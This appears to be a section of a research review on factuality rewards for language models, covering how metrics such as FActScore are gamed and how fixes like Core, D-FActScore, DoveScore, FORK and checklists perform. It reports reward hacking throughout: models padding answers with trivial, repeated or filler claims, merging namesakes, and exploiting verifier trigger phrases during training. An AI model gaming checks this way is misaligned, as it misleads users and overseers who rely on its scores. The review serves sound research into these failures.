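Factual precision counts claims, so an answer can score higher by repeating one safe fact in different words. In an example from *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a biography of Joe Biden gets a perfect score by repeating that he is a human. To show that models can learn to game the metric, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few biographies by hand in two styles. One style used statements true of almost anybody, and the other repeatedly paraphrased the safest facts. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write more in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral and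 the much weaker GPT-2 on the results.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the Core filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored badly, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

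Their repair, Core, is a filter between claim extraction and verification. It starts from a list of claims that are true of nearly any subject, such as "she is a person" and "she is famous". A small model then estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given that list, and the claim's weight is

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given the trivial claims)

The filter drops any claim that follows from the list, because its weight is near zero. From the remaining claims, the program selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. Suppose an extractor turns one sentence about Orla Tennefoss into "She led an expedition to Svalbard in 1926", "She led an expedition to Svalbard" and "She led an expedition". The first implies the other two and is the least predictable, so only the first goes to the verifier, and the sentence counts as one claim.

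The weights also stop a model from getting partial credit by listing alternatives. If an answer says a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the sentence gives one true claim and one false one, for a precision of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

The filter also changes the scores of ordinary answers, lowering Mistral's score on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. It lets through any trivial claim that the list doesn't imply, such as "She collected plants", which then counts as much as any other claim.

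Jiang and colleagues taught the trick with examples, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning would discover it, but an experiment on a different task suggests that it could. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features such as the user's role. A program can compute exactly which features determine each decision, so the researchers could track the true quality of every explanation while training the model on a flawed check.

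The flawed check tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set never made it fail. After 150 updates, the model scored 0.940 on this check, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

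### True claims that add up to a falsehood

Most checkers judge each claim separately, so they can pass a paragraph that is false as a whole. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), a Llama 2 model writes that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death year belongs to a man of the same name in American football. FActScore rates the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two men.

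Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had five models write biographies from retrieved passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both FActScore and a corrected version, D-FActScore. D-FActScore groups the facts a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against a single person's page.

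| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, and FActScore rewards such copying, but Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. Choosing between them by FActScore would favour Llama, the more misleading model.

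These models made this mistake without being trained on a factuality reward. Such a reward could make the mistake more common, because a model that has run out of facts about one person can add true ones about a namesake. Chiang and Lee did not test this, and the standard biography test, FActScore, would be unlikely to detect it because, according to Jiang and colleagues, its set of people leaves out ambiguous names.

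An automatic version of D-FActScore uses language models to group and verify the facts. It measured a gap of 9 points between Llama's two scores, while the human annotators found 16, so it misses much of the problem. It also depends on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, the checker would first have to work out which person each page is about.

The order of events can mislead as well. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman, Amy, who leaves a violent partner and later goes out with another man. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have caused the violence, although every event happened. The paper's benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, GPT-4o-mini listed the events, a program shuffled them to four degrees,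 and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary in the shuffled order.

One test measured how often a checker scores a true summary above one with its events shuffled, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore got 50.5%, and the best method that checks sentences separately got 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini got 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source, but its score fell from 68.8% on the most heavily shuffled summaries to 58.6% on those with the fewest events out of place.

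Zheng and colleagues' fix, DoveScore, multiplies the precision of the event claims by the share of event pairs in the right order. It scores descriptive claims by precision alone, then averages the two scores, weighted by the number of claims of each type. Suppose a summary has five events and five descriptions, all true, but four of the ten event pairs are reversed. Its FActScore is 100%, while its DoveScore is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 80%. On MontageLie, DoveScore reached 65.3%, only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text, and it did slightly worse on the least shuffled summaries.

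Putting events in the wrong order doesn't raise a claim-level score, so training doesn't encourage it, but training doesn't correct it either. Claim-level scores also miss false causal links. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, where both claims are true but the causal link is false.

### Statements that the evidence can't settle

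Extractors leave out opinions, advice and predictions. If the Tennefoss biography ended with "Her reputation will only grow" instead of the claim about Russian, it would be about as long as before, and its precision would rise from 7/10 to 7/9. Checking the whole answer for contradictions wouldn't help, because nothing in an encyclopedia can contradict a prediction.

For statements that do count as claims, the result depends on how well documented the subject is and on the rule for unsettled claims. Let p be the probability that a claim is true and d the probability that the evidence settles it either way. If the verifier makes no mistakes and d is the same for true and false claims, a claim passes with probability

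- "supported by evidence": d × p
- "not contradicted by evidence": 1 − d × (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a careful claim that is 90% likely to be true and an invented one that is 5% likely to be true. In this example, the evidence is enough to judge 95% of claims about a well-documented subject and 5% of claims about an obscure one.

| Claim | Passes "supported" | Passes "not contradicted" |
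|---|---|---|
| Careful, well-documented subject | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Invented, well-documented subject | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Careful, obscure subject | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| Invented, obscure subject | 0.3% | 95.3% |

When a verifier rewards claims that are supported by evidence, a careful claim about an obscure subject scores slightly lower than an invented claim about a well-documented one. Training with this rule therefore encourages a model to omit obscure details even when it could state them correctly. If the verifier instead rewards claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, an invented claim about an obscure subject scores higher than a careful claim about a well-documented one, so training does little to discourage the model from inventing obscure details.

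Switching rules doesn't make a reward better at training a model to be accurate on obscure subjects. Under both rules, a careful claim is about 81 percentage points more likely to pass than an invented one when the subject is well documented, but only 4 points more likely when it is obscure.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related incentive in logic and programming tasks. The reward there goes to a model that declares a statement derivable, or a program correct, without proof and whether or not the declaration is true. The "not contradicted" rule similarly rewards claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted.

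The lenient rule does not always lead to more invented claims. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, the model mostly dropped unsupported claims from its biographies. However, their training set left out prompts with little web evidence, so the model was trained little on the subjects where invented claims would be least likely to be penalized.

Another option is to leave out unsettled claims and divide the number of supported claims by the number that are supported or contradicted. On average, this gives p at every level of documentation. However, it requires a verifier that can tell a contradiction from missing evidence, which Song and colleagues found difficult for language models. It also doesn't penalize inventions about undocumented subjects. The truthfulness model that Li and colleagues trained only on settled claims has a similar gap, since it has to extrapolate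 to claims that Wikipedia doesn't address.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

A verifier that makes random mistakes weakens the training signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, most of them on mathematics and programming. For rewards of 1 or 0, they describe the effect with this formula:

average reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × correct reward

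FP is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and FN is the share of right answers it rejects. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FP term from the expected reward and leaves the signal multiplied by 1 − FP − FN. If a verifier is wrong 17% of the time on both true and false claims, about the rate for Li and colleagues' truthfulness model, this factor is 0.66.

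Models can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing them for up to 15% of whole groups of answers. Claim verifiers make mistakes on individual answers, so the result for individual answers is probably the relevant one.

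Systematic verifier errors are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to cause them. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. One makes its mistakes at random, so no wording helps a false claim. The other always accepts a false claim that contains a certain phrase. A false claim with the phrase earns more reward on average than a true claim without it. Training makes the phrase more common, and the share of false claims that the verifier accepts can climb from 10% towards 100%.

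Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems and trained two small models against it. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed final accuracy. Rejecting right answers written in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every answer by about the 50th update, and the models stopped improving.

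The results were more varied when the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", a model began its answers with the word, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic and levelled off at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. With "python", it wrote code, made up its output and fell to 0.6%. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and how much reward it gained by using it, and the model did not exploit a word that worked only half the time. The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome, since accuracy collapsed completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

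Models can exploit factuality rewards because the verifiers are language models, which tend to be too lenient. On one mathematics test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. When researchers trained a model against a judge that was easily fooled by stock opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another study, closer to factuality, rewarded medical answers for meeting a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

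### Wording and misleading evidence

Research on attacking fact-checkers shows which features of a claim a model might learn to change. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) generates claims worded to mislead language models that check facts by searching. Some of its attacks steer the search towards unhelpful results, and others disrupt the fact-checker's reasoning about what it finds. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work in which rewriting formal claims in colloquial language made the right evidence much harder to find.

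These attackers set out to fool a finished system, but a model in training can also change its wording and keep whatever scores well. Which wording scores well depends on how the reward treats claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. If it accepts them, the model can gain from wording that confuses the search, and if it requires supporting evidence, the model gains by phrasing its claims the way its sources do.

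Training on reasoning tasks provides some evidence of this sensitivity to style. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a verifier that scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

Attackers can also tamper with the evidence that fact-checkers use. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that verdicts become less accurate as attackers add more fabricated documents, and that removing or altering the real evidence also disrupts checking. Similar errors can occur in training even if nobody plants documents. If popular web pages repeat a false story, a reward based on web searches can reinforce the model for repeating it.

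### How well the defences work

Scoring the finished model with a different verifier, as Chen and colleagues at Meta did with the original VeriScore, can reveal that the model has learned the quirks of the verifier used in training. But changing the verifier's language model may not be enough, because language-model judges share many mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimates that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

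Reliability weighting reduces the influence of doubtful verdicts. FARCA, Xie and colleagues' method for scoring claims within a model's reasoning, gives a verdict more weight if removing the evidence changes it. This helps when a verifier is guessing, but not when true evidence supports a misleading claim. In the Dick Hanley biography, removing the line about the other man's death would change the verdict, so FARCA would give that verdict more weight. Correcting for the verifier's overall error rate can also fail, as it did in one test where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

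Removing duplicates with Core closes the loophole of earning credit for repeated claims, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only as a metric. Comparing every claim with every other takes 870 checks for a 30-claim answer, although a small model can run them in parallel with other work. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained would also have an incentive to exploit the small model's errors, since a paraphrase the small model failed to recognize would count as a new fact.

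Scoring the whole answer as all-or-nothing keeps padding from raising the reward and lets the verifier notice how claims fit together. On MontageLie, GPT-4o-mini did 14 points better when it judged the whole text than when it judged atomic facts for FActScore. However, the model can get the full reward from a single mistaken verdict. In one experiment with a yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

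Designers can check verifiers for these faults before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, padded and wrong ones, and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The exact verifier never did. The verifier that the model learned to exploit by padding did so 21% of the time, and one that checked only the final decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. This audit, combined with a short trial run and whether a verifier scored too high or too low, predicted the kind of failure that training would produce, but not the amount of damage, which varied between repeated runs.

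The equivalent test for a factuality reward would compare the score of an accurate biography with the scores of padded, merged, vague and partly invented versions. Even a thorough audit of this kind covers only the tricks its designers thought of. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. They found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

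## Rewarding detail, relevance and coverage

A reward for precision alone favours answers that leave things out, so designers also reward answers for what they contain. They count an answer's supported claims, have a judge compare it with another answer, or check it against a list of facts.

### Three terms in one reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Chen and colleagues at Meta presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, an answer with T claims, S of them supported, earns

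reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

An output in the wrong format earns −1 instead. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The third rewards relevance and general quality. J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting version of the model being trained. It also writes the reference answer, so the term discourages training that makes answers worse than they were.

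The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table leaves out the relevance term and compares the Tennefoss biography, in which seven of ten claims are supported, with a reply that makes only two claims, both supported.

| λ | Biography (7 of 10) | Short reply (2 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

The short reply earns a higher reward until λ reaches about 0.03. Raising λ also makes the model less cautious, because it lowers how likely a claim must be to be right before adding it to the biography raises the expected reward. That threshold is 64% when λ is 0, 63% when λ is 0.01, and 56% when λ is 0.1.

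With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. If the judge prefers the biography to its own answer but doesn't prefer the short reply, the biography scores 0.74 and the short reply 0.67, even without a detail term.

### Filler claims

Precision and detail don't measure whether a response answers the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered information on immigration law and gave a long series of correct facts about it. The answer was precise and detailed, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

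A filler claim is a supported claim that doesn't address the question. Adding 20 true statements about mosses to the Tennefoss biography would raise the first term of its reward from 0.64 to 0.87 and would also raise the detail term. Amatya and colleagues point out that S/(T + 1) grows with the number of claims when precision stays the same, so the formula rewards filler even with λ at 0.

The relevance term reduces the benefit of filler but doesn't always cancel it. Suppose padding the biography loses it the judge's approval, which lowers the reward by 0.1. Four filler claims would add only 0.097, but five would add 0.114, more than making up for the loss. The term may still work in practice because training changes answers gradually, and a model whose first few filler claims don't raise its reward is unlikely to learn to add more. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a tenth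 of the training, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler.

### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of long-form prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
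|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers even less often. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant, which had inflated both precision and the count of supported claims.

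The detail term can't be the whole cause of that change, because with λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The precision term, which filler also raises, probably caused most of it. The two runs may also have differed partly by chance, since the table has one result per setting.

Adding relevance instead of detail lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points. This version produced the paper's main results, so the main model was trained without the detail term, although the abstract describes its reward as combining precision, detail and relevance. Its answers still contained more supported claims than the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues report a 23% increase from an average of 23.5 claims, but the untrained model's scores on the six benchmarks average 24.1, which makes the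 increase about 20%.

The increase was also uneven. The number of supported claims barely changed on the LongFact and FAVA benchmarks but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark where the win rate fell below 50%, to 47.1%. Filler would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible.

The researchers also trained the model with DPO on pairs ranked by precision. The DPO model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They credit online training's better result to both the reward and the method. However, the DPO pairs had no relevance signal, and online training without one also had a win rate below 50%.

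### Counting claims up to K

A count of supported claims doesn't show how many an answer should contain. F1@K, a common evaluation score, sets a target of K supported claims and combines precision with the shortcut for recall, S/K up to a maximum of 1:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The combined score is low if either part is low, so a single safe fact and a long list of errors both score poorly. But the choice of K can change which answer scores highest. The table also includes a longer biography in which 20 of 40 claims are supported.

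| K | 2 of 2 supported | 7 of 10 supported | 20 of 40 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.00** | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.44 | **0.82** | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.47 | **0.67** |

Song and colleagues set K for each domain to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore lower every other model's recall. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of K changed scores more than any of the five training methods they tested did.

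Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, although the formula Song and colleagues published caps it. Reporting the count avoids the choice of K, but it doesn't show whether 30 claims is a lot or a little for a given question, and like recall, it doesn't detect filler.

Choosing K is easy when the task supplies the claims. One task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) requires a model to write a text containing exactly the claims on a given list, so K is the length of the list.

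### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning, which Li and colleagues at Baidu released in September 2025, makes a checklist of facts for each open question. They sample answers from the model before reinforcement learning, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and minor details. For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduces about 38 supported claims per question to about 11. The model has stated every fact on the checklist correctly at least once.

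During training, another model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two scores follow:

checklist recall = consistent items / all items

checklist precision = consistent items / (consistent + contradicted items)

Suppose the checklist for Tennefoss has ten items, and the biography states six correctly, gets her birth year and the year of the expedition wrong, and omits two. Its checklist recall is 60% and its checklist precision is 75%. The claim that she taught herself Russian isn't on the list, so it affects neither score. The truthfulness model, which scores every claim in the answer without searching, has to catch errors of that kind.

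The best-performing version gives truthfulness a weight of one half and checklist recall and checklist precision a quarter each. The reward also includes a small score for general quality and a length penalty that starts above 850 tokens and reaches 1 point at 2,048. Filler can't raise the checklist scores, but it can still raise the truthfulness score because that score is an average over claims.

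The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongFact recall uses a K of 64, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
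| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The checklist alone increased coverage but slightly lowered precision on LongFact. Truthfulness alone raised precision much more and barely changed recall on LongFact, but the judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The combination improved on the untrained model in every column and had higher recall than the checklist alone. On LongFact, recall rose from 72.9% with no weight on truthfulness to 77.6% with half, and fell only when the weight on checklist recall dropped to zero, although Li and colleagues write that moving weight from the checklist to truthfulness consistently lowers recall.

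The method also worked on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions. Recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. The win rate was 97.6%, but the GPT-4.1 judge ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours a model that has learned to say much more.

Starting from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Li and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims, which came close to these gains.

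| Reward | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| FActScore | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

Counting claims produced almost all of the gain in recall. The checklist's remaining advantages were 2.6 points of precision and 9 points of win rate. But recall with a fixed K counts any true claim, whether or not it answers the question, so it can't measure relevance, the main benefit a checklist should have. Win rate is the only reported metric that filler could lower.

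### Three attempts to lengthen answers

A model trained on an all-or-nothing factuality reward tends to write less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Peking University and Xiaomi, December 2025) tried three ways to prevent this.

The main reward included the density penalty. A judge compares the answer with reference documents and subtracts 0.2 points if the answer only answers the question, 0.1 if it includes some relevant detail, and nothing if it is rich and comprehensive. Accuracy rose greatly with this reward, but the answers still got shorter. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B went from 8.5 claims per answer to between 4.2 and 4.5, depending on whether the reward also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

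The researchers also tried an informative win rate, which gives 1 point if a judge, instructed to ignore accuracy, rates the answer as more informative than the one the model gave before training. The number of claims hardly rose. They suspect that the earlier answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge, despite its instructions, kept choosing the shorter, more accurate new answers.

Only the claim-count ratio made answers longer. It divides the number of claims in the answer by the number in the earlier answer, capped at 1. The increase came late in training, and the method had the lowest accuracy of the three on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and FActScore biographies. The low accuracy is predictable, because a false claim raises the ratio as much as a true one. By contrast, the detail term in the Meta reward counts only supported claims. The paper presents the comparison as training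 curves and gives no figures for the loss of accuracy.

### Listing what the question calls for

*From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026), by much of the same team, replaces general measures of detail with a list of key points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of required and optional points, and a third model merges the two lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for the required points. Optional points can add at most 0.2 more, and only if the answer covers every required point. For a question about Tennefoss with eight required points, an answer covering six would score 0.6, however many optional points it included.

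The researchers compared this coverage score with the detail and relevance terms from the Meta reward, using the same training prompts for every version. In the table, "fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and "coverage" is the score for key points. Both are averages over four tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported | coverage |
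|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 22.3% |
| Support and key points | 25.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 45.7% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |

With the DeepSeek model, adding key points to the support reward nearly tripled coverage and lowered the share of fully supported answers by about one percentage point. The general detail and relevance terms raised coverage much less and lowered support by a similar amount. With Qwen, every increase in coverage came with a fall in support. The test favours key points to some extent, because the same kind of list is used both to reward the model in training and to measure coverage.

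The support-only reward also hurt Qwen's creative writing, lowering the rate at which a judge preferred its text to a fixed comparison model's from 20.8% to 10.8%. Adding both key points and a small relevance term to the reward raised the rate to 29.2%.

### Coverage without precision

Training on key points alone produced long answers instead of short ones. Qwen's claims per answer rose from 16 to 36, and fewer than one answer in ten was free of unsupported statements. In October 2026, *Eat Your Precision* examined this failure in medical and scientific questions and proposed a remedy.

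In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, each with a weighted checklist. The standard reward is recall, the weighted share of the checklist that an answer satisfies. Recall soon levelled off, but the answers kept getting longer. Asked about coughs and allergies, the trained model gave a full answer, signed off with good wishes, and then began answering the same question again, repeating this several times.

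The remedy, FORK, adds a precision term that is stricter than factual precision, because a sentence has to be both correct and necessary. A language model judges correctness. For necessity, each item on the checklist carries one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If two sentences both give Tennefoss's birthplace, each gets half a credit, and a sentence about the biology of moss gets none unless the checklist asks for it. A sentence is necessary if its credits reach a threshold that the language model sets for the answer. The reward combines the two scores:

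reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. The table shows results on medical questions outside the training set. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and length is relative to the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
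| Recall, with "necessary" and "correct" added to the checklist | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Training for recall alone made answers almost four times as long, and the judge nearly always preferred the untrained model's answers. Two general instructions on a long checklist made little difference, probably because an answer could fail both and still satisfy the rest. Rewarding a judge's overall preference kept answers short but gained less than half as much recall.

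With β at 1.25, FORK had about the same recall as the recall-only reward (35.8% and 35.7%), with answers less than half as long and precision of 49.0%. The paper also highlights answers 2.6 times shorter, but those come from the β = 1 model, whose recall is 3.2 points lower. The abstract reports a rise in win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, but the 10.6% is for a rival method that adds new checklist items during training. The standard reward's win rate is 3.1%.

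The way the two scores are combined affects the results. When the researchers averaged precision and recall instead, precision rose by 2.1 points and recall fell by 6.3, because high precision could make up for poor coverage. FORK prevented new errors more than it removed old ones. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the untrained model's answers at 4.90 out of 7, compared with 3.77 after training for recall alone and 4.81 after FORK.

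### Which terms improved the trade-off

A reward term improves the trade-off between precision and detail if it raises one without lowering the other. Otherwise, it shifts the balance between them. For example, raising β from 1 to 1.25 increases recall by 3.3 points but lowers precision by 4.2 points. The claim-count ratio also made answers longer but less accurate.

The detail term in the Meta reward is harder to classify. With the relevance term in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15 supported claims and lowered precision by only about one point, but the win rate fell by 8.7 points. Many of the extra claims were probably filler, so the model had traded relevance for detail. The relevance term slightly lowered precision and the number of supported claims, but the claims it removed were probably filler too.

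The clearest improvements came from combining a list of what the answer should contain with a separate check on whether its statements are true. Li and colleagues' combined reward beat the FActScore reward on both precision and recall, FORK had nearly twice the precision of a coverage reward at the same recall, and key points raised the DeepSeek model's coverage with almost no loss of support. Qwen3-4B was the exception, because key points raised its coverage but lowered its support. The benefit of key points may therefore depend on how much a model leaves out, since the support-only reward had cut the DeepSeek model's coverage by more than half and Qwen's by about a quarter.

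## Rewarding citations that support the claims

A factuality reward can also require the model to cite a source for each claim. The verifier then compares the claim with that source instead of looking for evidence itself. If the biography of Orla Tennefoss dates her expedition to 1926 and cites an encyclopedia entry, the verifier only has to check whether that entry gives 1926.

When the reward is for citations that support the claims, the model in training searches for and chooses the evidence, instead of the verifier searching for it. The model earns the reward by finding one source that supports its claim, regardless of what other sources contain.

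### Human judgments of quoted evidence

The first rewards of this kind came from people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts from pages. The program stored each extract with its page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the stored extracts and cited them.

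The training data were about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which annotators chose between two answers with references. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these choices. They required references because annotators can judge whether a passage supports a claim more accurately, and with less disagreement, than they can judge whether the claim is true.

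Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Annotators preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and, with citations removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing the best of 64.

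In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, answer from pages returned by Google Search and follow each answer with a document title and a single extract. They limited which tokens the model could choose while quoting, so every extract matched its page word for word. Annotators rated an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and supported if the extract was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs.

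The table gives the share of answers that annotators found both plausible and supported, on 115 short factual questions and 121 questions from ELI5.

| Model | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

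Reinforcement learning added about ten points to the first answer's score. Choosing among many sampled answers added more, and when answers were chosen this way, the fine-tuned model did at least as well on short questions without reinforcement learning as with it. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the sampled answers too similar for the choice to help as much.

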